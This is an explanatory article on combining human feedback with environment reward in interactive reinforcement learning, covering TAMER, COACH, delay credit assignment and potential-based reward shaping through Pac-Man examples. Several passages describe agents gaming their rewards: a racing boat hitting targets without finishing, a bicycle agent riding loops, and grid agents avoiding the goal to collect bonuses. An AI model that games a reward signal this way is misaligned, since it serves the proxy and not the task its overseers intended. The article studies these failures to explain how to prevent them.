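# Combining human feedback with reward signals in interactive reinforcement learning

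## What the agent learns from: environment reward and human input

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an *agent*, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a higher total over time. In *interactive* reinforcement learning, a person takes part while the agent is still learning, by judging what it does, suggesting a next step or taking over the controls. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes the person's role as tailoring particular parts of the learning algorithm, either to improve its performance or to fit its behaviour to a task. Human input is used largely to speed up learning. The survey notes that basic methods can need millions of samples before they find good behaviour, and a person who already understands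 the task can spare the agent some of them.

The agent learns from two sources. The *environment reward* is the number that the task gives after each action, and it defines success. *Human input* is anything a person contributes during learning. In the usual training of language models on human preferences, there is often no task reward; the main exceptions are mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the substitute, an estimate of reward that the system learns from people's judgements. Where a task reward does exist, interactive reinforcement learning keeps it as the measure of success, and the person helps the agent earn it.

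### A small game of Pac-Man

Almost all the vocabulary can be illustrated with a small version of Pac-Man. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) used it to test a way of learning from human feedback, and *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used it again. The board has 5 by 5 squares, two food pellets and one ghost. Pac-Man is the agent, and at each step it takes one of four *actions* (up, down, left or right), staying in place if a wall blocks it. The *state* is the information available to it before it chooses: its own position, the ghost's position and direction, and which pellets are left. That makes at most 25 × 25 × 4 × 4 = 10,000 states, few enough to list in a table.

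The environment reward is +10 for a pellet, +500 for clearing the board, −500 for running into the ghost and −1 for every step. One game is called an *episode*, and a *run* is the complete training of one agent from its starting point, usually over many episodes. The board is small because longer runs would take too much of the volunteers' time. Yu and colleagues measured about an hour and a half for an average run, and a run on the medium-sized board took roughly eleven times as long.

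The agent's aim is to maximise its *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The choice of γ greatly affects how much distant rewards count. Yu and colleagues set it to 0.7, so a 500-point win ten steps away adds only about 14 points to the return, little more than a pellet eaten now. Griffith and colleagues used 0.99, so the same win adds about 452 points.

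A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. To find a good policy, many agents estimate the return that follows from taking each action a in each state s. This estimate is called the *Q-value*, Q(s,a). Once the Q-values are accurate, the agent only needs to take the action with the highest one. Early in training they are inaccurate, and an agent that always followed them would keep repeating the first thing that worked. So the agent also has to *explore*, trying actions that do not currently look best. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, the agent moved at random one time in ten and otherwise took the highest-valued move. Without human help, it needed roughly 30,000 episodes to settle on a policy.

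### Two rules for updating a Q-value

After each step, the agent corrects the Q-value of the action it just took. Two rules for doing this recur in the literature on human feedback. In both, r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has reached, a′ is an action in that state, and α (alpha) is a step size that scales each correction.

Q-learning: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

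SARSA: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Each rule compares the old estimate with a slightly better-informed one, namely the reward that actually arrived plus the discounted estimate of what comes after it, and moves the old estimate part of the way there. They differ in what they assume comes after. Q-learning assumes the best action available in the next state, by the agent's current estimates, whether or not the agent goes on to take it. SARSA uses the action that the agent really takes next. (The name spells out the ingredients: state, action, reward, state, action.)

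Yu and colleagues used γ = 0.7 and α = 0.3. If every Q-value starts at zero and Pac-Man happens to eat the last pellet, it collects 10 + 500 − 1 = 509 points, and the Q-value of that final move rises from 0 to 0.3 × 509, or about 153. The move before it gets no credit for the win until Pac-Man next passes through the same two states, when Q-learning gives it 0.3 × (−1 + 0.7 × 153), or about 32. Credit for the win moves back through the table one step at a time, which partly explains the 30,000 episodes.

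The two rules lead to different behaviour when the shortest path to a pellet runs right beside the ghost. An agent that moves at random one time in ten will sometimes run into the ghost there. SARSA's estimates include those accidents, so the agent learns to favour a safer detour. Q-learning's estimates leave them out, so the agent favours the short path and keeps running into the ghost occasionally for as long as it explores. The rules differ in a similar way when a person picks the next move. SARSA's update uses the value of that move, while Q-learning's uses the value of the move the agent currently rates highest.

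Yu and colleagues sort existing methods by the component that the human signal alters: the reward, the value estimate, the policy, or the action the agent ends up taking. Changing the reward r changes what the Q-values estimate. A method that alters only the action leaves the task's reward unchanged, but it affects which actions the agent can learn from.

### What a person can contribute

The simplest human input is *feedback*, a person's judgement of what the agent has just done. Griffith and colleagues used a label, "right" or "wrong", that could follow any move. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the person need not know how to solve the problem, only whether an action turned out to be correct. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, note that people can judge a performance they could not give themselves,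 such as flying a simulated helicopter, and often know an agent has done badly without being able to work out why. Some systems also collect feedback that demands more of the person. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) separates *evaluative* feedback, which only rates the action, from *corrective* feedback, which also indicates how the action should have been different.

*Advice* concerns the agent's next action, such as going left or leaving a pellet for now. The adviser therefore has to know a good move, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that advice-based methods generally assume a person whose own policy is close to optimal in at least part of the task. The agent can use advice before it makes a mistake. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) states that advice can guide both the agent's choice of action and its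 exploration, but that most systems combining advice with deep neural networks apply it only to the current state and then discard it. Recent work tries to store and reuse advice. The adviser can also be another program that can already do the task, and many experiments use one.

In an *intervention*, a person blocks the agent's action or takes over control for a while. Interventions are used mostly in robotics, where a bad action can break something. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes people stepping in when the robot's own exploration becomes unsafe or gets nowhere. A takeover demonstrates what to do instead, and it also implies that the person disapproved of what the robot was about to do. Sirius, one of the robot systems that *UniIntervene++* reviews, uses both kinds of information, treating takeovers as corrections and as evidence of how far the person trusted the robot at that moment.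 HIL-SERL, another of these systems, stores the corrected steps with both its human demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and learns from both sets of data.

In the last kind of input, which looks least like teaching, a person plays against the program in a two-player game. *Player co-modelling in a strategy board game* reports experiments in which a human always played white against a learning program, with a reward of 100 for a win and −100 for a loss. The human neither rated the program's moves nor suggested any. Playing against a human changed the positions the program faced, and the program learned from the environment reward. Preliminary results from that line of work suggested that a program trained only against itself ends up weaker than one that also faces a person. In the experiments that *Examples as Interaction* (2009) reviews, sessions of only ten games against a human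 alternated with sessions of 1,000 games of self-play, and ten human games at a time worked better than one.

### From Cobot to TAMER

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi count Cobot among the first reinforcement learning systems with a person in the loop. In *Cobot* (2001), Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe it as a software character in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, that proposed topics of conversation, introduced users to each other and started word games. Users could reward or punish it with typed commands, and a hug or a spank also counted, at a lower weight. Over five months, 254 users gave it feedback 3,171 times. This feedback was Cobot's only reward, because nobody could write a formula for good social behavior. In 2006, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal combined human and environment reward in an agent that ran Q-learning on their sum. Their user study found that people used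 the reward signal both to comment on past actions and to encourage actions they hoped to see next. The signal therefore mixed feedback with advice, while the algorithm assumed it was all feedback on past actions. In 2008, Knox and Stone removed the environment reward altogether in TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER agent learns to predict the person's feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction.

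### Why the two sources complement each other

TAMER does not use the environment reward, which makes sense only when none is available, because the reward contains useful information. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes what human feedback and environment reward each provide that the other lacks.

Knox and Stone use chess as an example of environment reward. A typical set-up gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. They call such a reward sparse and delayed, because a good move and a blunder in the middle of the game both receive 0 and the agent learns nothing from the reward until the game ends. The reward in the small Pac-Man game is slightly more informative because of the pellets, but for most moves it is no more informative than in chess. For example, a step towards food and a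 step into a dead end with the ghost behind both receive −1.

Even so, the environment reward is "flawless by definition" in Knox and Stone's sense. Together with the rules of the environment, it determines which policies are best, so an agent that earns the highest possible return is doing the specified task as well as possible. But that task may not be the one the designers wanted. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an agent trained to race a boat that scored most by hitting targets along the course, and so never finished. Combining such a reward with human feedback helps only if someone notices the mismatch.

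Human feedback has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The trainer has some idea of where a move leads, so a "wrong" for stepping into the dead end already takes account of the capture three moves later. It also arrives as fast as the trainer can react, so the agent does not have to wait for the end of the game and work backwards. But people make mistakes, set low standards and get bored, and they may comment rarely, even if each comment is informative. Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, although it had learned to match the preferences of the users who had clear ones. Isbell and colleagues put this down partly to users getting bored with its repertoire and partly to satisfied users no longer giving feedback. It would therefore have been wrong to treat silence as indifference or falling reward as failure.

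In the 2008 paper on TAMER, Knox and Stone compared their human-trained Tetris agent with four programs that learned from the game alone. By its third game, the TAMER agent cleared about 66 lines on average, while the best of the other programs had reached five and most were still playing at random. With more games, three of the four far surpassed it. One cleared 3,183 lines after 1,500 games, and a genetic algorithm reached 586,103 after 3,000. The fourth peaked at 50 lines. These figures come from separate papers with separate implementations, so the exact ratios mean little, but the gaps are too wide to be explained by those differences. Knox and Stone saw the same pattern in Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Agents with a human trainer did much better in the first few episodes, but many of the agents that learned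 from reward overtook them later.

They wanted a combined method to learn as fast early on as an agent trained on human feedback, and to perform as well later as one trained on environment reward. A combined method succeeds if it collects more environment reward than either source would have produced alone, whether in total over training or at the end of it. They did not count the trainer's approval.

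## Turning a person's signals into training data

When a person presses a "good" button, the agent receives a number and a time. Before the agent can learn from them, the designer has to decide which action the person was judging and what the number measures.

### Which action the person meant

People take at least about 0.2 seconds to react to what they see. This delay hardly matters in a slow game. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had people train TAMER agents on Tetris. The agent placed less than one piece a second, so each press of a feedback button clearly applied to the latest piece. Their Mountain Car agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so it started another action before the trainer could respond to the last one.

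TAMER spreads each signal over several recent steps. The designer chooses a probability distribution f for the person's delay. If a step began t₁ seconds before the press and ended t₀ seconds before it, its credit c is the probability that the delay lies between the two:

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t₀ to x = t₁

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely, which gives a density of 2.5 per second. Suppose the trainer presses "good", worth +1, just as a step ends. The last four steps then produce these labels:

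| Step | Seconds before the press | Overlap with 0.2–0.6 s | Credit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 | none | 0 | none |
| Second latest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.25 | +1, weight 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 | +1, weight 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.375 | +1, weight 0.375 |

The credits add up to 1. The latest action gets none, because nobody could have reacted to it yet.

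*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used labels in exactly this form to train a deep neural network on screen images. Each step keeps the full +1, and the weight sets how much an error on that step counts. The original TAMER instead averages the steps' features, weighted by credit, into one training example and fits the prediction for that example to +1. It can therefore rate one of the steps far above +1 and another below it.

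A badly chosen distribution can send nearly all the credit to the wrong actions. Warnell and colleagues found this with an Atari bowling game. Trainers tended to wait to see how many pins fell before giving feedback, usually two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. A distribution that Knox and Stone gave as an example, with most of its mass below one second, assigns only about 1 percent of the credit to actions that old. A flat distribution reaching back four seconds assigns them more than half. Although the comparison was small (nine trainers against eight), agents trained with the flat distribution scored better, as expected from these percentages.

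### Fitting the feedback model and acting on it

From these labels TAMER learns a *feedback model*, Ĥ(s,a), which predicts the feedback a person would give to action a in state s. This is ordinary regression. When one step gets all the credit for a signal h, and the model is a simple table, the update is

Ĥ(s,a) ← Ĥ(s,a) + α [ h − Ĥ(s,a) ]

The Q-learning rule includes a term, γ max Q(s′,a′), for what comes after the action. TAMER leaves it out, which amounts to setting γ to zero. Knox and Stone saw no need to add up future feedback because the trainer's judgement already takes an action's consequences into account. TAMER therefore only has to assign credit to actions within a second or so of the feedback, which is easier than passing credit back from a distant win.

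Because the agent acts on Ĥ alone, the predictions do not have to match the trainer's feedback in size, as long as they rank the actions in the same order. Knox and Stone also did not need to add random exploration in their two tasks. If the agent keeps doing something unwanted, the trainer punishes it until the predicted feedback for that action drops below that for another action, which the agent then tries. This fails when the trainer has never thought of the best action.

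In Mountain Car, 19 people trained agents this way. The four without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

### Four meanings of "good"

TAMER's update assumes a particular meaning for the numeric feedback. At least four interpretations are in use, and their differences are easiest to see with a single button press.

Suppose Pac-Man moves right at a junction and the trainer presses "good" once, for +1. Earlier, the trainer praised the same move with two quick presses, which the system added together, and the agent's stored number for the move is now 2. The highest stored number in the next square is also 2. Let α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. Suppose also that an agent that stores preferences instead of scores currently moves right 40 percent of the time.

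| What the +1 measures | What happens to "move right" |
|---|---|
| A reward for this step | Score becomes 2 + 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 × 2 − 2) = 2.16 |
| The long-run value of the move | Score becomes 2 + 0.2 × (1 − 2) = 1.8 |
| A label: this was the right action | The move becomes more probable as the correct one; the size of the praise does not matter |
| An advantage: better than the agent's usual behaviour | Preference rises by 0.2 × 1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12 |

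So the same praise raises the score on the first reading and lowers it on the second, because if +1 measures value, the trainer has lowered an earlier estimate of 2.

The value reading is how *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) interprets TAMER: the trainer has an ideal policy in mind, and the feedback roughly equals the Q-value of the action under that policy. Griffith and colleagues took the label reading in their Pac-Man work, with a probability calculation that allows for mistaken labels. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, proposed the fourth reading. The *advantage* of an action is

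A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the average return from state s under the agent's current policy, and Q(s,a) is the Q-value under that same policy. It is the only one of the four that changes when the agent's behaviour changes and the task and the trainer's goal stay the same.

The first reading has lost most of its support. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the recognition that human feedback is not an environment reward as the main theoretical contribution of this line of work. Recent systems still treat feedback as an environment reward because this is easy to implement.

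### What people did with a reward button

All four readings assume that the press is about something the agent has already done. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested that assumption with 18 people playing a video game called Sophie's Kitchen. Sophie, a simulated robot running Q-learning, had to learn to bake a cake by fetching flour and eggs, mixing them in a bowl, putting the batter in a tray and putting the tray in the oven. Players could send a reward between −1 and +1 at any moment by dragging the mouse, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The learning algorithm ignored the choice of object, which the researchers used only to learn what players were trying to communicate.

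The instructions described the messages as feedback and told players that they could not tell Sophie what to do, but many tried anyway. For eight players, fewer than half of their object rewards were about the object Sophie had last used. The clearest evidence was that 15 of the 18 players gave a positive reward for an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf while Sophie faced it. That state is not an achievement, so the reward could only mean "pick this up". TAMER's delay distribution would misplace these rewards just as Q-learning did, because it assigns credit only to earlier behavior.

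A later version of the agent accepted guidance as well as feedback, and in a second user study it learned significantly better on several measures.

On average, 69.8 percent of players' rewards were also positive, and most players gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still mostly wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players wanted to encourage the robot, or stopped using negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them. Players averaged 0.77 rewards per action, and this rate rose over the first three quarters of the session. In interviews, they said they gave more feedback because they had come to see that it was working. Other studies report that trainers give less feedback over time. The players in this study adjusted their feedback to what they thought of the learner, which a fixed reward function does not do.

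### Feedback that depends on the agent's policy

Feedback could taper off simply because trainers get tired. MacGlashan and colleagues wanted evidence that fatigue could not explain, so they had people judge the same action after seeing different histories.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. After every step they set a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats). The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two episodes, one group watched a bad dog walk straight through the forbidden squares, a second watched a dog take a safe but roundabout route, and a third watched a good dog take the shortest safe path. In the third and last episode, all three groups watched the dog take the safe but roundabout route.

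People rated the first step of the last episode +9.8 on average if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had not changed, and −10.8 if it had been good. The first group's ratings differed significantly from those of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. All three groups rated the same step, so the rating depended on what people believed about the dog's usual behaviour.

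The numbers fit the advantage formula only loosely, though. An action the agent always takes has an advantage of exactly zero, yet people gave the unchanged dog a rating of −18.3. The dog that had got worse should have received the lowest rating but did not. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the policy, but much weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It keeps no score for each action. It stores a policy π with adjustable parameters θ, and each piece of feedback f moves the parameters directly:

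Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

Positive feedback moves θ along the gradient ∇π(s,a), which makes the action more likely, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s,a) compensates for common actions receiving more feedback. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, these steps lead to a policy that no small change can improve.

MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a state that has three actions. If the actions have long-run values of 2, 6 and 10, the middle action has an advantage of about 6 − 2 = +4 while the agent nearly always picks the worst, so it deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always picks the best, its advantage falls to about 6 − 10 = −4 and it deserves blame. The advantage of the best action shrinks from about +8 towards zero over the same period, so praise for it should fade as the agent adopts it. Professional animal trainers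 give feedback in much the same way.

The first danger of treating such signals as a fixed reward is that the learner may repeat a loop of moves to collect reward instead of finishing the task. In one simulation, MacGlashan and colleagues gave +1 for every move that matched the best route across a small grid and +5 for reaching the goal. With their discount factor γ of 0.99, an agent that keeps stepping forward and back collects a return of about 50, while one that walks the nine moves to the goal earns less than 15. Q-learning therefore learned to avoid the goal, while TAMER and COACH both did well.

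When feedback equaled the advantage, COACH did best over 99 runs. Q-learning was still failing after 100 episodes in 14 percent of runs, and TAMER never improved in 29 percent. But the test used a simplified version of TAMER. According to the published rule, this version added each signal to a running total instead of regressing towards the signal. The 29 percent figure therefore does not directly measure the method that Knox and Stone described.

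A trial with a real robot shows the problem with regression more clearly. The trainer taught a wheeled robot running TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large number, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer praised it once, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the robot's prediction for staying still, so it lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward. The same effect caused the drop from 2 to 1.8 in the Pac-Man example. Under COACH, any praise for staying still would have strengthened that behaviour. COACH learned all five behaviours in the robot trials, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. However, the trainer was one of the paper's authors and used techniques that suit COACH.

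COACH handles delay differently from TAMER. On the robot, which acted every 33 milliseconds, COACH matched each signal to the action six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier and gave gradually less credit to the actions before that. For ordinary feedback of +1 or −1, the credit halved about every half second. For a special reward of +4, it took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could praise a whole sequence of actions at once.

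COACH also leaves out the discount factor, as *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) points out. It therefore behaves as if γ were 1 and can settle on the wrong policy when distant rewards should count for less. The paper's version multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. The paper proves that this version converges whether the trainer gives rewards, labels or advantages, as long as the trainer is consistent. This is useful because a designer rarely knows in advance which of the three a trainer will give.

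### Does weighting recent feedback solve the problem?

Knox and Stone anticipated something like this in 2009, when they described the trainer's feedback as a "moving target" because people probably raise their standards as the agent improves. They had not tested this idea, but they concluded that a TAMER agent should use a learning method that can follow a changing target. Regression with a constant step size does this by weighting recent feedback more heavily. With α = 0.2, the latest label for an action contributes 20 percent of the prediction, the one before it 16 percent, and the tenth most recent less than 3 percent.

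Giving recent feedback more weight deals with the virtual dog reasonably well. If people start to punish a route they used to praise, the prediction for that route soon falls. The weighting does not help when praise for the best action fades, because the agent only gets new labels for actions it takes. The prediction for the best action falls with each fainter reward while the predictions for other actions stay the same, and the weighting makes it fall faster.

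Neural networks complicate both methods because they usually need to reuse old data. Deep TAMER stores all feedback and keeps training on random samples from the whole session. Warnell and colleagues report roughly ten of these updates for every four triggered by new feedback. Feedback from early in training therefore keeps its influence, and much of the emphasis on recent feedback disappears.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep COACH, which stores windows of up to ten steps, each window ending in a +1 or −1 from the trainer. When it reuses a window, it corrects for how much more or less likely the agent is to take those actions now. But a +1 meant that the agent was doing better than its usual behaviour at the time, and the correction does not update that comparison. Even so, the agent learned to walk to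 a gold block in the video game Minecraft, and to patrol the edge of a room, from fewer than 100 signals and 10 to 15 minutes of training per task. The trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved, as expected if feedback reflects advantage. Both trainers had co-written the paper, so they knew what kind of feedback the algorithm was designed for.

### Silence

Most steps get no feedback. If feedback is treated as a reward, silence counts as a reward of 0, and Q-learning updates on it. In the Pac-Man example, that update would lower the score for moving right from 2 to 1.96, even though nobody objected to the move.

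TAMER skips the update when the trainer gives no signal, because the trainer may have looked away or may have been satisfied with the result and stopped giving feedback. COACH also makes no change, but it treats silence as zero feedback, meaning that the action was about as good as the agent's usual behaviour. This lets a trainer stop praising a well-learned action without the agent forgetting it. Deep COACH also gives steps without feedback a share of the next signal in their window.

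A trainer's silence can also be informative. If a trainer only corrects mistakes, saying nothing signals approval. SABL, an algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues review, estimates how often a particular trainer gives explicit praise or blame, so it can also learn when the trainer gives no feedback.

### Feedback from brain activity

A signal that the person does not have to send would avoid silence altogether. When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic response, the *error-related potential*, which electrodes on the scalp can pick up through electroencephalography (EEG). Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained a neural network to estimate from EEG the probability p that an observer had just seen an error. They added the result to a sparse task reward that registered only success and collisions:

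total reward = environment reward + β (0.5 − p)

The combination weight β sets how strongly the brain signal affects the agent's reward. A confident detection of an error subtracts up to half of β from the reward, and an uncertain one (p near 0.5) subtracts almost nothing. The agent was a simulated arm with seven joints, which had to pick up an object and carry it past obstacles.

Without the brain signal, the arm succeeded 22 percent of the time. It succeeded 37 percent of the time when the signal's weight, β, was 0.3, and 14 percent when β was 0.5. The standard deviations are larger than the averages, so the exact ranking of the weights is uncertain. Still, at β = 0.3 the signal sped up learning for nearly all of the twelve people whose recordings the researchers used.

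Those recordings came from a public dataset of people watching robot actions in an earlier experiment. Nobody watched this arm learn, so the study does not show how well the method works with a live observer. The study also treats the signal as a reward, which carries a risk. At β = 0.5 the arm had the fewest collisions and the fewest successes. Kim and colleagues attribute this caution to amplified noise in the signal. The formula may also contribute, since it gives the arm a small reward for every step that does not look like a mistake, including steps that get it no closer to the goal.

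## Where to add human feedback: reward, value estimate or choice of action

Kim and colleagues added the brain signal to the arm's reward. A designer with a feedback model Ĥ(s,a) and an agent that learns Q-values can instead incorporate the feedback into the Q-values, or use it only to influence the agent's next action, without changing the learning rule.

In 2010 Knox and Stone compared eight options. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, named the four that had worked and tested them again. ("MDP reward" means environment reward. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task.) In the 2010 study and the first part of the 2012 study, a person trained a TAMER agent and then left. A second agent then learned from the environment reward with the help of the first agent's feedback model, which no longer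 changed. The 2012 study also included live training.

### Four techniques at one junction

The four techniques use the same prediction Ĥ(s,a) and a combination weight β:

Reward shaping: R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + β Ĥ(s,a)

Q augmentation: Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + β Ĥ(s,a), both when choosing an action and when updating

Action biasing: Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + β Ĥ(s,a), only when choosing an action

Control sharing: with probability min(β, 1), take the action with the highest Ĥ; otherwise choose as usual

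In control sharing, β is a probability, so its values cannot be compared with those in the other three techniques. All four use the model's predictions instead of the trainer's button presses, so the feedback affects steps the trainer never commented on, and it continues to have an effect after the trainer has left.

Suppose Pac-Man can go left or right at a junction, and its Q-values are 7 for left and 6 for right. The true value of left is also 7. Going right gives a reward of −1 and leads to a move worth 10, so with γ = 0.9 its true value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The feedback model predicts −1 for left, +1 for right and 0 for the move after right. The agent learns by SARSA, with α = 0.5 and β = 2 (0.5 for control sharing).

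| Technique | Values compared (left, right) | Next move | Stored Q(right) after one move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 7, 6 | Left | 7 |
| Reward shaping | 7, 6 | Left | 8 |
| Q augmentation | 5, 8 | Right | 6 |
| Action biasing | 5, 8 | Right | 7 |
| Control sharing | 7, 6 | Right half the time, otherwise left | 7 |

Reward shaping changes the reward for going right from −1 to +1 without changing the next move. The Q-value therefore moves towards 10 instead of the correct 8. With action biasing, Pac-Man goes right immediately, and the ordinary update then moves the Q-value towards 8. Control sharing leads to the same update whenever Pac-Man goes right.

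Q augmentation changes both the choice of action and the update. The agent always adds 2 to the stored value of 6 before using it, which gives 8. This already equals the target, so the update leaves the stored value at 6, and the agent correctly treats the move as worth 8.

Suppose the trainer is wrong and going right is worth only 6. With action biasing, Pac-Man still goes right, since 6 + 2 is more than 7 − 2. But the stored Q-values are correct, so Pac-Man goes left once β falls below 0.5. In their 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone multiplied β by 0.98 after each episode. From a starting value of 2, it would fall below 0.5 after 69 episodes. With reward shaping, the stored values would have moved towards 8 for right and 5 for left, and as β fell, the agent would have to unlearn them by playing both moves again.

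### How a bonus can beat the goal

Reward shaping can also make the agent avoid the goal altogether. Suppose the agent is one step from a goal worth 8, with γ = 0.9. It can also step back and forth nearby, and the feedback model predicts enough praise to add 1 point to every such step. If the agent does this for ever, it collects

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

An agent that maximises this shaped return never finishes. The danger grows with γ. If only every second step earns the bonus, the loop is worth about 5.3 at γ = 0.9, which is less than the goal, and about 10.3 at γ = 0.95.

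Randløv and Alstrøm reported the best-known case in 1998, as Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) describe in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. Their agent was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and received an extra reward that seemed reasonable. Instead of riding to the goal, it rode in a loop and collected the extra reward repeatedly. The grid agent that MacGlashan and colleagues trained with +1 for every good move avoided its goal for the same reason.

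Reducing β removes the incentive eventually. The loop in the example is worth 10β, so if β starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.98 after each episode, the loop becomes worth less than the goal after 12 episodes. But an agent stuck in the loop never finishes an episode, so β never falls unless the designer also limits episode length.

### Shaping rewards that cannot create a profitable loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe in any environment. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The added reward for moving from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

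F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose neighbouring states A and B have potentials 0 and 10, and γ = 0.9. Moving from A to B earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is discounted to 0.9 × −10 = −9 because it happens one step later, so the round trip earns no shaping reward in total. If the goal has potential 0, going from A through B to the goal also earns 9 − 9 = 0, so only the environment reward determines which path is better.

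The same cancellation happens on any path. Each intermediate state contributes its potential once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure, with equal discounts. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

total added return = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task with episodes, the designer can set the potential of every final state to zero. Every policy's return from a given starting state then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). The best policy's Q-values in a state s all fall by Φ(s), so the ranking of actions in that state does not change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cites later work showing that giving final states nonzero potential can change the policy the agent learns, because ending an episode in a high-potential state then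 earns an extra bonus.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that were not differences in potential.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial Q-values are higher by the potential Φ(s). The potential therefore acts as a set of starting estimates. Good estimates speed up learning, but even a safe reward can slow it down if its estimates are bad.

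Raw human feedback does not meet the condition. To meet it, a trainer who says "good" when the agent moves from A to B would have to say "bad", slightly more strongly, when it moves back. The players in Sophie's Kitchen gave mostly positive rewards, so their signals would not have cancelled out. Potential-based rewards also depend only on where the agent was and where it ended up, so two actions that take it from the same start to the same end must earn the same reward. A trainer may praise one and criticise the other.

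In 2010, Knox and Stone tried turning the feedback into a potential, setting each state's potential to the highest feedback that the model predicted for any action there. This technique had the least effect of the eight. Knox and Stone suggest that human feedback mostly reflects how the actions available in a state compare and carries little information about which states are better. Another possible explanation they give is that the trainers had adapted to TAMER, which would not have used information about states.

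### Potentials for actions

Eric Wiewiora and colleagues extended the idea to potentials that depend on the action as well. In *look-ahead advice*, the added reward is

F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

The learned Q-values now differ from the true ones by Φ(s,a), which can vary between actions, so an agent that picks the action with the highest learned value could choose wrongly. At the junction, let Φ(s,a) = 2Ĥ(s,a), which is −2 for left and +2 for right. The true values are 7 for left and 8 for right, but the learned values are 9 and 6, so the agent would go left. When it chooses, the agent has to add Φ(s,a) back to the learned values, which restores 7 and 8.

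Q augmentation does the same thing. Its update compares r + γ[Q(s′,a′) + βĤ(s′,a′)] with Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a). Rearranging the terms gives a correction of

r + [γβĤ(s′,a′) − βĤ(s,a)] + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

The part in square brackets is look-ahead advice with the potential βĤ. Knox and Stone point out that the two methods are equivalent if there are finitely many states and actions and adding the same number to every action value in a state does not affect the agent's choice.

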